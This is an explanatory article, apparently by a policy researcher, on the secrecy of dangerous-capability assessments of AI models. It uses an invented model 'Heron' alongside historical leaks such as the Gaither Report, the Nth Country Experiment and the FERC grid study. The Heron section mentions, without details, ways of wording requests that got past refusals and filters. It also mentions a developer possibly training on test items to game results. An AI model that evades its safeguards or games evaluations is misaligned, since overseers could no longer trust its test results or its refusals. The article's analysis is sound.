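# Confidentiality of dangerous-capability assessments shared with governments

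## What does a dangerous-capability assessment contain?

A dangerous-capability assessment is a written judgment, based on tests, of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could give someone serious help with a cyberattack, a weapon or another large-scale harm. AI companies write these assessments about their own models, often before release, and government institutes write them too. A limited set of officials receives the complete versions, while the public may get a shorter version or nothing. Officials want the details so they can prepare, for example by having software flaws fixed before attackers find them. But the details could also help an attacker, and some could embarrass a company or a government. How much of an assessment must stay secret, and whether it can, depends first on its contents.

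*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI model as a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and often gets its abilities by learning from data. Developers do not program those learned abilities directly, so they have to test the model to find out what it can do. A model can also work as an agent, planning and acting over many steps with little human oversight, for instance by running commands on a computer. Many tests of hacking ability are run on agents.

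An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what a model can do. In December 2024, for example, the American and British AI safety institutes published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports that the American testers used 40 publicly available hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best older model in the comparison solved 35%. The British testers used 47 challenges of their own choosing. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best older model solved 46%. Models have become far more capable since then, but evaluations still take a similar form.

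The percentages are evaluation results. An assessment adds a judgement about what they mean. For o1, the judgement was that the model was roughly on a par with its predecessors, apart from some extra skill in cryptography. Song and colleagues say the purpose of risk assessment is to find out how severe and how likely a harm is, and whether it crosses a threshold that demands action. Readers need a lot of supporting material to judge such a conclusion. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for the score that would count as dangerous, how the testers wrote and graded the questions, the set-up they ran the model in, and human results on the same test. They expect the checklist to extend easily to cybersecurity.

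The main civilian recipient in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include unclassified evaluations of risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The page's title is the center's newest name, but the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in May 2026 still use the older one. In October 2026 the administration was planning to put three of the center's senior officials under two White House officials, according to a report in The Information, cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

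The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director this role. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) receives these assessments. It is the government body that tested o1 under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

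### An invented assessment, layer by layer

Suppose a company called Alder has tested a new model, Heron, for hacking ability and sends the assessment to CAISI and the NSA before releasing the model. Alder, Heron and all the numbers are invented. The assessment has six layers, which differ greatly in who could misuse them and who needs them. Alder cannot set a firm date when secrecy will end for most of them, because each layer stays sensitive until something makes it useless to an attacker.

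The first page gives the headline finding, which is that Heron can break into the network of a typical mid-sized company and take control of it without an expert's help. Nobody could attack a network with that finding alone, but a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service would learn from it that Heron is worth stealing, or worth renting under a false name. A trader could use it to bet on the shares of Alder or of security firms. More people need this finding than any other part of the assessment. A minister, a hospital's head of security or a bank regulator can decide to speed up repairs and hire outside help without knowing how Alder ran its tests. The finding loses most of its sensitivity once Heron is on sale or a rival model has matched it, because anyone can then discover the same thing by testing the model.

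The assessment next reports that Heron completed 31 of 50 tasks, its predecessor 12, and a group of professional testers working under the same time limit 24. Disclosing these totals adds little to the danger of disclosing the headline. A breakdown by type of task adds more, since an attacker could see where Heron is reliable and where it would waste his time, and a competitor could see where Alder is behind. Government analysts need the breakdown and the margins of error to check that the headline follows from the evidence and to compare Heron with other companies' models. Competitors lose interest in the scores soon after release, when outsiders can run their own tests, but an attacker may find the breakdown useful for as long as people use Heron.

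The assessment also contains the test items, which are the 50 tasks themselves. Alder took 20 from public collections and wrote 30 in private (the British testers of o1 used a similar mix of 15 public challenges and 32 private ones). The most likely risk with a private item is that its text enters a later model's training data. The model can then recall the answer without having the skill, which makes the test result misleading. This could happen by accident, or a developer could do it on purpose, and Song and colleagues want evaluation materials kept secure to make such gaming harder. Items are more directly dangerous when they copy a real target, such as the control system of a particular water utility. This layer may need protection the longest, because an item stays sensitive for as long as anyone relies on the test, possibly for years. If an item leaks, the testers can only replace it.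 The few people who need the items are mainly other evaluators. One sample task is usually enough for everyone else, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for one example with the model's response.

The fourth layer is elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full capability. A model often does much worse when it gets only a question than when it also has software tools, several attempts and a way to recover from its mistakes. The version of o1 that the two institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers rewrote their instructions and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They warned that a better-prepared version might score higher. In biology, o1's results improved when the American testers gave it specialist software.

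Heron likewise completed 14 tasks without any additional set-up and 31 with Alder's full set-up. A description of that set-up would show anyone with access to Heron roughly how to get from 14 to 31. Parts of it would probably work on other companies' models too, so the description can stay sensitive after Heron is out of date, until the techniques are common knowledge. Competitors would also want it for commercial reasons. Government testers need it to repeat the result and judge whether 31 is close to the most Heron can do. They also need to know which safeguards were on during the test. Digital Policy Alert notes in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* that developers may give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and scores from those models are not directly comparable with scores for the product on sale.

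The data files behind the document contain the raw outputs, which are everything Heron wrote and did during the tests. In tests on real software, Heron found nine previously unknown flaws and produced working attack code for four of them. Anthropic says that a real model, Claude Mythos Preview, has found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Any competent criminal can use an unrepaired flaw without having the model or the skill to find the flaw himself. This layer also has the clearest expiry date, because a flaw's value falls once the maker has issued a repair and users have installed it. That may take weeks for a web browser and years for industrial equipment that its owners seldom update.

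Software makers need the raw outputs most, but they are not on Alder's distribution list. An official at CAISI or the NSA who receives the nine flaws cannot repair them and has to pass them on. Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would check reported flaws and coordinate the repairs. If the raw outputs are kept strictly secret, the flaws go unrepaired.

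The assessment ends with the weaknesses in Alder's safeguards. Heron is trained to refuse requests for help with break-ins, and separate filters block suspicious conversations, but Alder's testers found three ways of wording or splitting up a request that got through. Any paying customer who read about these methods could use them the next day, without having to steal anything or get special equipment. Alder's engineers need the full details, and so does a government tester who has to confirm that the repairs work. Other developers may need them too if their models share the weakness. The details of each weakness stay sensitive until Alder fixes it, and may stay sensitive afterwards if the same method works on other models.

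The layers are more dangerous together than apart. A criminal learns from the headline that Heron is worth the effort, from the elicitation methods how to get the most from it, and from the safeguard section how to get around its safeguards. Separating the layers is therefore an obvious precaution. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a version of it in which the public report omits hazardous details, but an independent body such as a government institute receives them.

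### Information hazards

These layers create information hazards. Bostrom (2011) defines these as risks that arise from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Three of the many types he catalogues closely fit the Heron assessment.

A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. Heron's nine flaws and the tricks that defeat its safeguards are data hazards. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed, and a headline finding could have this effect. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. If a government publicly focuses on one of the many ways to do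 harm, it helps someone who wants to do harm choose among them.

Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding it may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom observes that clumsy suppression often backfires. He did not try to weigh the harms of disclosure against the benefits of open information, so calling something an "information hazard" means that releasing it could cause harm, but does not settle whether a government should keep it secret.

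### The Nth Country Experiment

Governments faced an early case of a dangerous one-line finding with nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project in the Second World War, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the bomb went off, and that the world's physicists had learned more from this than they could have from anything else (quoted in Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). About twenty years later, an American weapons laboratory ran what amounts to a dangerous-capability test, with people in place of a model.

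The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how hard it would be for the next country, the "Nth" one, to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. In May 1964 it assigned the problem half-time to two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapon design. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left for other work at the laboratory. According to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the goal was a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield. The physicists could use any published source and ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, provided that its staff also relied only on open information.

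In the Nth Country Experiment, all technical questions and answers had to be in writing. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the organizers feared a weapons expert would otherwise reveal something through a facial expression. The work took about three person-years. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the finished design on paper, using its own secret computer programs.

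The physicists used only public sources, but their work was secret from the moment they wrote it down, because American law treats nuclear-weapon design information as "Restricted Data" no matter who produces it or how. Such information is often called "born classified". The two men therefore held security clearances to protect information they were producing themselves. They also learned from other people's precautions. In the autumn of 1965, a secretary hurried around the building to collect seminar notices that had gone out before anyone had declassified them. The physicists had paid the seminar no attention until then, but they recorded in Frank's report that the commotion led them to conclude the seminar's material was important to the laboratory.

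Only the barest form of the headline finding was unclassified. In 1968, when Dobson and Selden were briefing officials at the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and elsewhere, Frank opened the briefing with a guide to what was secret. It was unclassified that the laboratory had run the experiment from open sources and that the experiment had succeeded. Almost anything beyond that was Secret-Restricted Data.

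The sensitive material in the 1967 report began in the preface, where Frank reduced the conclusions to two statements. Both are blacked out in the public copy, which the Energy Department released in 1995 after a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American law that lets anyone ask for government records. Burr found that the department had removed the specific conclusions on whether the design was practicable. It had also removed the list of published works that the physicists had read, even though every title on it was already public. Burr thinks the reviewers did not want to make anyone more confident that they could design their own bomb. In Bostrom's terms, the reading list was an attention hazard and the conclusions were an idea hazard. By 1967 everyone knew that a bomb was possible, but a would-be builder did not know whether this approach, with these books and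 so little effort, would lead to one that worked.

The deletions also left the public with a claim it could not check. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) pointed out that many people cite the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design, although the passages that would settle the matter are missing. The surviving parts of the laboratory's own critique suggest that the designers were too sure of the expected yield. The only contrary evidence that Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, had was Dobson's memory of a remark that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein suspected that the real yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

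Records released later suggest that the experiment succeeded. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified records, has published a heavily redacted transcript of the briefing, in which Frank tells officials plainly that it did. A State Department notice from the same collection describes the design as "workable". How well it would have worked is still secret after almost sixty years. Readers would be in much the same position if a government released Heron's headline finding and withheld the rest. McCaslin and colleagues similarly complain that some company reports give results without enough method to judge them.

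### Reasons for confidentiality

The Nth Country deletions were made for security reasons, out of fear that an enemy or a terrorist would gain strength from the information. Companies and governments also keep assessments confidential for commercial and political reasons. The three kinds of reasons are easy to confuse because they can apply to the same page.

There are both security and commercial reasons to protect Alder's elicitation methods, for example, because they would help attackers and rival companies. Under Executive Order 14409, which covers both concerns, developers may give the government early access to covered models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Commercial secrecy is ordinary and often legitimate, but it can hide bad news. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about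 its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it.

The political reasons for confidentiality concern blame and reputation. A government that has just told voters that AI risks are under control may not want Heron's headline finding in the newspapers. An agency that saw the finding and didn't object to the release may not want it there either. Bostrom calls this an embarrassment hazard and treats it as more than a shabby motive. He cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent, and seemed to debate less well, after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. Officials may likewise write down fewer of their doubts about a model if they expect them to become public.

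Outsiders sometimes cannot tell why findings are withheld. When the US and UK institutes reported on o1, only the US institute published biology findings. The announcement said that UK AISI was not publishing its own results in that field "at this time", but gave no reason.

### How information gets out

Heron's headline could end up in a newspaper in four ways, which call for different precautions. In a leak, someone who has access to the assessment but no permission to disclose it, perhaps an agency official, tells a reporter. In a breach, an outsider steals the file, usually by hacking Alder, an agency or a contractor that holds a copy. In an accidental exposure, an employee discloses the assessment without meaning to, for example by saving it in a folder that anyone on the internet can open, or by covering a passage with a black box that a reader can remove. Lawful disclosure is release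 that the rules allow or require, such as when Alder publishes a summary or an agency answers a FOIA request. The public copy of the Nth Country report was released this way, which is why its conclusions had been removed.

The way an assessment gets out affects which layers are exposed. An official who has read only the first page can leak only the headline, but can do so from memory over the phone, which securing the document cannot prevent. A hacker who reaches the server may take all six layers at once, including data files that no official has ever opened. An exposed folder reveals whatever it contains. Normally, only a lawful disclosure gives someone the chance to review the pages first and decide what to remove.

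## How have secret military assessments reached the press?

Governments wrote secret assessments of dangerous capabilities long before anyone tested an AI model, and newspapers have reported on some of them. Four American cases show how much of such a document tends to become public and what officials can do afterwards. The documents covered the country's exposure to a Soviet nuclear attack, the ease of making germ weapons, the theft of weapons designs and the damage from an air raid. In all four cases, reporters learned of the contents from people with access. Nobody outside government can count the assessments that stayed secret, so these cases cannot show how often leaks happen.

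### The Gaither Report, 1957

In April 1957 the National Security Council, where the president meets senior defense and foreign-policy officials, ordered a study of how to protect American civilians in a nuclear war. The panel became known as the Gaither Committee after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the Ford Foundation. Illness forced Gaither to step back in September, and Robert Sprague, an industrialist, finished the work. By then the panel was also asking whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack and strike back. It briefed President Eisenhower and the council on 7 November, four days after the Soviet Union launched its second satellite.

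The panel judged that the Soviet threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, because Soviet long-range missiles could destroy the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground before the United States had many missiles of its own. The panel wanted 600 long-range missiles by mid-1963, while the Defense Department was planning for 130. According to *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* (Gwertzman, 1973), the panel proposed spending $19 billion more on weapons and $25 billion on civil defense over five years. An annex gave a timetable of when each side would be stronger.

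Officials tried to restrict access to the document. The council's executive secretary asked for special precautions and strict need-to-know access in a cover note that the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints with the report. Even General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO's forces, did not see it. But more than ninety people, including advisers and staff, had taken part in the study. Sprague remembered an audience of 60 or 70 at the November briefing, and almost thirty years later he told the broadcaster WGBH that he had left out one finding because the group was too large. He and his deputy instead told Eisenhower privately, in front of the military chiefs, that the bombers could not retaliate if the only warning came from detecting an attack already on its way.

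The rest reached the press in pieces. A newspaper columnist reported in August that the study existed. By late November, newspapers were describing its proposal for a nationwide network of fallout shelters and its warning that Soviet missiles might soon offset the American bomber force. The White House confirmed the group's existence on 25 November after questions from the press, according to the N.Z. Press Association's report at the time, *Atomic Attack Defences*. The fullest account was Chalmers Roberts's front-page story in the Washington Post on 20 December, headlined "Secret Report Sees U.S. in Grave Peril" and reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*.

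Morton Halperin concluded in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961) that the leaks apparently came both from inside the administration and from members of the panel. Some members had a reason to leak the report. The National Guardian (1958), a left-wing weekly, wrote that several had reportedly urged Eisenhower to publish it to alert the public, and that he overruled them and stamped it top secret. Gaither did not join the campaign for publicity and told a news conference that such reports to the president are never made public.

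#### Accurate recommendations, exaggerated danger

Senator Joseph Clark said on the Senate floor that Roberts's story accurately stated the major findings, and that many senators, himself included, knew this. But according to the record of a National Security Council (1958) meeting on 6 January, Gordon Gray, who ran the agency that had sponsored the panel, complained that public claims about the report were much worse than its contents. Vice President Richard Nixon agreed, calling the published accounts "fantastically worse" than the report. He also observed that most of the panel's recommendations had appeared in Roberts's story.

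These judgments are compatible because a reporter can list the recommendations correctly while he or his rivals overstate the danger behind them. The panel's main warning was about 1959 and after, but some of the press reported it as a statement about the present. James Hagerty, the White House press secretary, attacked this claim on 28 December. The N.Z. Press Association's *Strength of U.S.* reports that he called stories of American weakness "at this time" untrue and contrary to the report, which he said found "just the opposite".

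Hagerty's denial also went too far. The text the government eventually released refers to the "current vulnerability" of the bomber force to surprise attack in quiet times, and calls for prompt action. Sprague had privately warned Eisenhower in even blunter terms. Readers in December 1957 therefore couldn't tell how much the press was exaggerating the report or how much Hagerty was understating it.

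#### Why the White House could not set the record straight

When reporters asked Hagerty whether the published versions were true and when they could have copies, he answered that the document was still secret. He could deny the broad impression the stories gave, but he couldn't show anyone the page that refuted it. A precise correction would have been worse for him, because an official who says that one paragraph of a story is wrong appears to confirm the others. Hagerty's obvious interest in calming people also gave sceptics a reason to discount what he said.

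Secrecy also led to a new error. On 20 December Arthur Krock, a columnist for the New York Times, inferred from what he knew of the report that the panel favored striking the Soviet Union first, and speculated that the government was hiding the report for that reason. Two days later he wrote that he had it on authority that the report contained no such thing. The mistake spread further than the correction. Halperin found that on 26 December broadcasts from Moscow and Beijing were already using distorted accounts of the report, and in March 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower about a "preventive war" that the report supposedly proposed. Bulganin named Krock as one of his sources.

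The obvious remedy was an official summary, which the council debated on 6 January. Gray wanted to keep the option open, and Eisenhower said he had not ruled it out. Treasury Secretary Robert Anderson preferred an oral briefing for selected members of Congress. Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, fiercely opposed any written summary, even one with the secrets removed. Nixon saw no particular problem in publishing the recommendations, but according to the National Security Council record, he worried about the effect on allies and other countries if they could read in the timetable when the United States expected to be weak.

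Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, had already checked how much of the report was new to Congress. His *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* (1957) compared it with secret testimony that he and his colleagues had given to a Senate subcommittee in November. With a few exceptions, such as a count of Soviet radars, the senators had heard everything significant that the panel had written about Soviet forces, and in far more detail. They had not heard the comparisons of American and Soviet strength or seen the timetable. So the administration was mostly guarding the panel's judgments, which it regarded as confidential advice to the president. For Heron, the invented AI model, the equivalent would be the headline finding more than the scores or raw outputs.

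The subcommittee still tried to get the document, but the White House refused to provide a copy or even excerpts, according to the 3 January entry in the LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025). The senators therefore had the underlying intelligence from Dulles and the conclusions from Roberts, but no official text connecting the two.

#### Release and hindsight

Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, refused to publish the report. The New York Times asked for it in 1972 under a new classification system, and the National Security Council said no. The newspaper appealed to a review committee chaired by John Eisenhower, the late president's son. On 10 January 1973 the committee ordered the release of everything except part of one paragraph. Gwertzman noted that this was the first time the committee had overruled an agency that wanted to keep something secret.

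By then it was clear that the panel had overestimated the Soviet Union. In the foreword to its 1976 reprint, the Joint Committee on Defense Production wrote that the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational long-range missiles at the time of the report. The "missile gap" never existed. According to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, the panel also credited the Soviet Union with 4,500 bombers and more than 500 submarines, when the US Navy had 108 submarines. Even an accurate newspaper account of the panel's findings therefore gave a misleading picture of Soviet strength.

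Gwertzman thought the concern expressed in the report had contributed to the belief in a missile gap, which helped Kennedy beat Nixon in the 1960 election. Publishing the report in 1958 might have let outside experts challenge the panel's assumptions sooner, though many of these came from intelligence that outsiders could not have seen.

The leak had less effect on policy than either side expected. Eisenhower raised defense spending slightly and accepted better protection for the bombers, but he did not adopt the program. Sprague believed that his private briefing put a third of the bombers in the air around the clock within a week, but according to War Room, a test program to raise their alert status was already under way. The administration acted on the finding about the bombers, which it had kept out of the large briefing, and largely ignored the shelter plan that newspapers had described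 in detail.

### Secret biodefense projects, 2001

On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects on germ weapons. The projects resembled modern capability tests more than the Gaither study did, because the people running them built things to find out whether an enemy could build them too.

In a project called Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that works against weapons of mass destruction, tested whether a small team could build a germ factory from parts on open sale, and whether anyone would notice. The team set up its plant at the former nuclear test site in Nevada in 1999 and 2000. It grew a harmless relative of anthrax with similar physical properties and made about a kilogram of fine powder. Bacchus went further than the Nth Country Experiment, which stopped at a design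 on paper.

In the second project, Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet that it feared was for sale abroad. The model lacked a fuse and some other parts. In the third project, which had not started, the Pentagon planned to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the vaccine given to American troops worked against it.

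The reporters had been researching a book on biological weapons, published that same autumn, and drew on interviews with current and former officials, many of them unnamed. It is not public how many of those officials had permission to talk. Some disagreed with the projects on substance. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lets its members keep small amounts of germs for protective purposes such as testing vaccines, but its ban on weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use has no such exception. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether the ban covered a bomblet copy built for defensive study. Former Clinton officials also told the newspaper that the work had been so poorly coordinated that the White House did not know its full extent.

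The story's facts proved correct. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, confirmed the anthrax plan the same day and said that the work complied with the treaty. The government could respond much more directly than Hagerty had, because it was defending the projects and did not need to deny what they were. The remaining dispute was over whether the projects were legal, and readers could follow it without the secret files.

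The disclosure mattered to diplomacy because it came after the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement in July that would have required treaty members to declare some of their defensive research and accept visits to laboratories. Officials told the reporters that a significant reason for the rejection was the wish to keep projects like these secret. Other governments could now see what inspections of American laboratories might have uncovered, and ask how the United States would react if a rival built the same things and called them defensive.

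The story also carried an information hazard, the type Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Readers learned that a few people with a modest budget could buy what they needed and make germs in quantity without attracting attention, though the story did not contain a working recipe. The attacks of 11 September came a week later, and soon afterwards somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) eventually blamed a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, who would already have known that anthrax could be produced.

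### The list of compromised weapons designs, 2013

The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts, many of them former officials or executives, that advises the Pentagon. Its report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, published in early 2013, warned that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The board deliberately made this general conclusion public while keeping confidential a version that listed weapons systems whose designs hackers had compromised.

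Someone gave that list to the Washington Post, and Ellen Nakashima reported on it in late May. It named more than two dozen major systems, including the Patriot and Aegis missile defenses, the F-35 and F/A-18 fighters and the Black Hawk helicopter. Outsiders had stolen the designs in a series of breaches, mainly of contractors' networks by most accounts, and then an insider leaked the government's list of what it thought they had taken.

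Nakashima attributed the thefts to Chinese hackers, citing military and industry officials who spoke to the newspaper. The board had listed the systems without naming a culprit. Nakashima's article made this distinction, but many later reports dropped it, and readers could easily conclude that the Pentagon's advisers had formally accused China.

"Compromised" was also vague, because the list did not show how much the hackers had taken from each program or when. One entry might mean the theft of a contractor's maintenance manual, and another the theft of detailed drawings of a radar. George Little, the Pentagon press secretary, replied that the department had full confidence in its weapons and denied that the intrusions had eroded America's technological edge, but he did not dispute that the list was real. In June the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Frank Kendall, told senators that he was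 reasonably confident about the protection of classified information on the F-35 but not at all confident about the unclassified part. Kendall's answer was more informative than the leaked list or Little's reassurance because he identified where the weakness was.

It is unclear who gained from the leak. The list was of limited use to the thieves, who already knew what they had copied but could learn which thefts the Americans had detected and, by omission, which they might have missed. It gave members of Congress, taxpayers and allied governments buying the F-35 a sense of scale that the public report had lacked. It also appeared less than two weeks before President Obama met China's new leader, Xi Jinping, in California, with hacking on the agenda. A source may have wanted to strengthen Obama's position or to force the subject on him, but the timing alone does not show whether the source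 had either aim.

In November 2013 the Pentagon began requiring contractors to protect unclassified technical information and report intrusions. The department had proposed a version of the rule in 2011, before the leak, so the leak should not be credited for it.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, and President Trump said they had been "obliterated". Within 24 hours, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, produced a first assessment of the damage from satellite photographs, without witnesses on the ground. Officials planned to use it to decide whether to bomb the sites again. The analysts marked their conclusion "low confidence".

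Late on Monday the administration posted the assessment of the strikes on Iran to CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress. CNN reported on it the next afternoon, followed by the New York Times. Both reported its central finding, that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. This account comes from Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak*, which relied mostly on administration sources who were angry about the leak.

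Those sources stressed that the assessment was preliminary, that it came from one of eighteen intelligence agencies and that its own analysts doubted it. None of this contradicts the networks' and newspapers' reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained instead that the public was hearing only a leaker's account of the intelligence, and that leakers describe such documents however they like. His complaint was fair, since nobody without access could compare the summary with the original. Two months later, however, AP was still describing the finding the same way.

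On 25 June John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, announced that new intelligence showed that several key sites had been destroyed and would take years to rebuild. A week later the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put the setback at one to two years. Both estimates were much longer than the assessment's few months, but they do not settle whether it was accurate, because they came from officials whose president had already declared the result and the evidence behind them stayed classified. The administration was in a better position than Hagerty had been in 1957 in one respect, because it was willing to release favorable conclusions from other secret intelligence within a day. It could therefore answer one undisclosed document with another, though the public could not check either.

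The White House promised a "war on leakers", and the FBI opened an investigation. The administration also planned to post less on CAPNET because, an official told Axios, information had leaked almost as soon as it went onto the system. The timing suggests that the leak came through CAPNET, but only weakly, because people in the Defense Intelligence Agency, the military command and the White House could have read the assessment on the same day or earlier, and any of them could have called a reporter.

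The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, Rick Crawford and Jim Himes, did not accept that Congress was to blame. They jointly asked for an investigation and for prosecution of whoever was responsible, and wrote that they knew of no evidence about the source. They offered to review their committee's controls but reminded the administration that the law requires it to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed.

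In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to AP's *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of damage from Iran strikes*, the agency's assessment had angered Trump. By then the FBI had announced no charge over the leak, and the leaker had not been publicly identified. The most visible penalty had fallen on the man whose analysts wrote the assessment. Analysts elsewhere could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome finding could hurt their careers whether or not it leaks, and that they should soften it or keep it off paper.

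### Motive, accuracy and consequence

The motives are clearest in the oldest case, because participants later testified and historians could read the files. Some members of the Gaither panel thought the public was in danger and the president was not doing enough. The officials who discussed the germ projects were at least partly arguing about law and policy. There is no good evidence of motive for 2013 or 2025, though the Trump administration claimed, before it knew who the leaker was, that the leaker wanted to undercut the president. People can disclose the same page because a finding alarms them, because they want to embarrass a superior, or simply because they like talking to reporters.

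In all four cases the reporters described the core of the document correctly, but the qualification tended to get lost. The Gaither panel was mostly warning about a date two years off, and readers heard that the country was already weak. The Defense Science Board had a list of names with no indication of how much was missing. The Iran analysts had low confidence in their estimate. A telephone call or a short article easily conveys the main finding but often omits the margin of error, which is a reason to state the uncertainty in the same sentence as the finding.

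The worst factual error was the columnist Krock's "first strike", a guess about a part of a document he had not seen. Officials could have prevented it with a short public summary. The 2013 board had in effect published one. The list still leaked, but readers could see how it fit an argument the board had already made in public.

Governments responded to the leaks in ways that mainly affected people other than the leakers. In 1958 the White House withheld the Gaither Report from senators who had already heard most of the intelligence behind it, and in 2025 the administration proposed sharing less with Congress before investigators had found a source. Harm to national security is harder to trace, because an adversary who learns something useful from a newspaper has no reason to announce it. A lack of visible damage is therefore weak evidence that a leak was harmless. The best-documented case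 of a foreign government using one of these leaks is Bulganin's letter to Eisenhower, which complained about a proposal that was not in the report.

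## What happened when regulators shared a study of the power grid's weak points?

Most of the intended readers of the four military assessments worked in government. A 2013 study of the American power grid also had to reach private companies, because they owned the equipment and would have to protect it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid, produced the study and spent months showing it to utilities and officials before its main finding appeared in the Wall Street Journal. *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) is the fullest account. It came from the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, which was led by Gregory Friedman and investigates FERC as well as the Energy Department.

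### From the simulations to the briefings

In February or March 2013, FERC's chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, told staff to identify the most important substations and simulate the effect of losing them. Substations raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, then lower it near homes and businesses. Wellinghoff later said he had wanted to check two reports, published in 1981 and 2012, that found the government unprepared for a long power failure caused by war or sabotage.

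Staff briefed Wellinghoff in March, and he mentioned the results at a meeting with industry officials the same day. In mid-April they gave him scenarios for the collapse of the national grid. He immediately asked for a closed meeting to show the industry the scenarios, along with maps of the substations. That month, gunmen shot 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The grid operator avoided a blackout, but Wellinghoff feared that the attack was a rehearsal.

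The people who built the simulations had not expected anyone outside FERC to see them, and they objected. One senior official wrote that the analysis "actually approximates and optimizes attacks" and would make a good road map for someone planning one. A senior official also asked Wellinghoff to show generic simulations instead of ones depicting real places, but he refused.

FERC staff then improvised by handling their own study under the rules for "critical energy infrastructure information", a label meant to protect engineering documents that companies sent in. Those rules let outsiders see a document if they had a need to know and signed a nondisclosure agreement. Staff later produced 106 signed agreements, 103 from the industry and three from federal agencies. Some federal officials and congressional staff saw the study without signing anything.

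Wellinghoff told investigators that nobody had formally applied the label and that he had not known about the agreements. But a senior official wrote in emails in April 2013 that Wellinghoff had agreed to the idea. The inspector general thought the emails supported the staff's account but could not fully resolve the conflict, because Wellinghoff's own emails from the relevant part of October and November 2013 were missing. FERC had been switching between email systems with inconsistent backups, according to Kuckro (2015) in *FERC moving to protect ‘sensitive’ information on the grid*.

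Staff also labeled versions of the study inconsistently, and parts of it left the building on a portable device and a personal laptop without authorization. Wellinghoff said people at the briefings only viewed the slides, but some Energy Department officials said they had received copies.

### Nearly a year without a classification review

An American official who is unsure whether information is classified must ask someone with the authority to decide before disclosing it. The agency then has 30 days to get an answer. FERC staff raised the question in July 2013, after a briefing to the National Security Council, but FERC did not request a formal review until July 2014. Senior officials later told investigators that they could not remember the first discussion.

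The question came up again in October 2013, when Wellinghoff briefed the energy secretary. Energy Department officials worried that the study might be classified, and the department told a specialist with classification authority to get a copy. The specialist wrote in mid-October that he had not classified it "yet", but he told investigators that he did not receive a copy until February.

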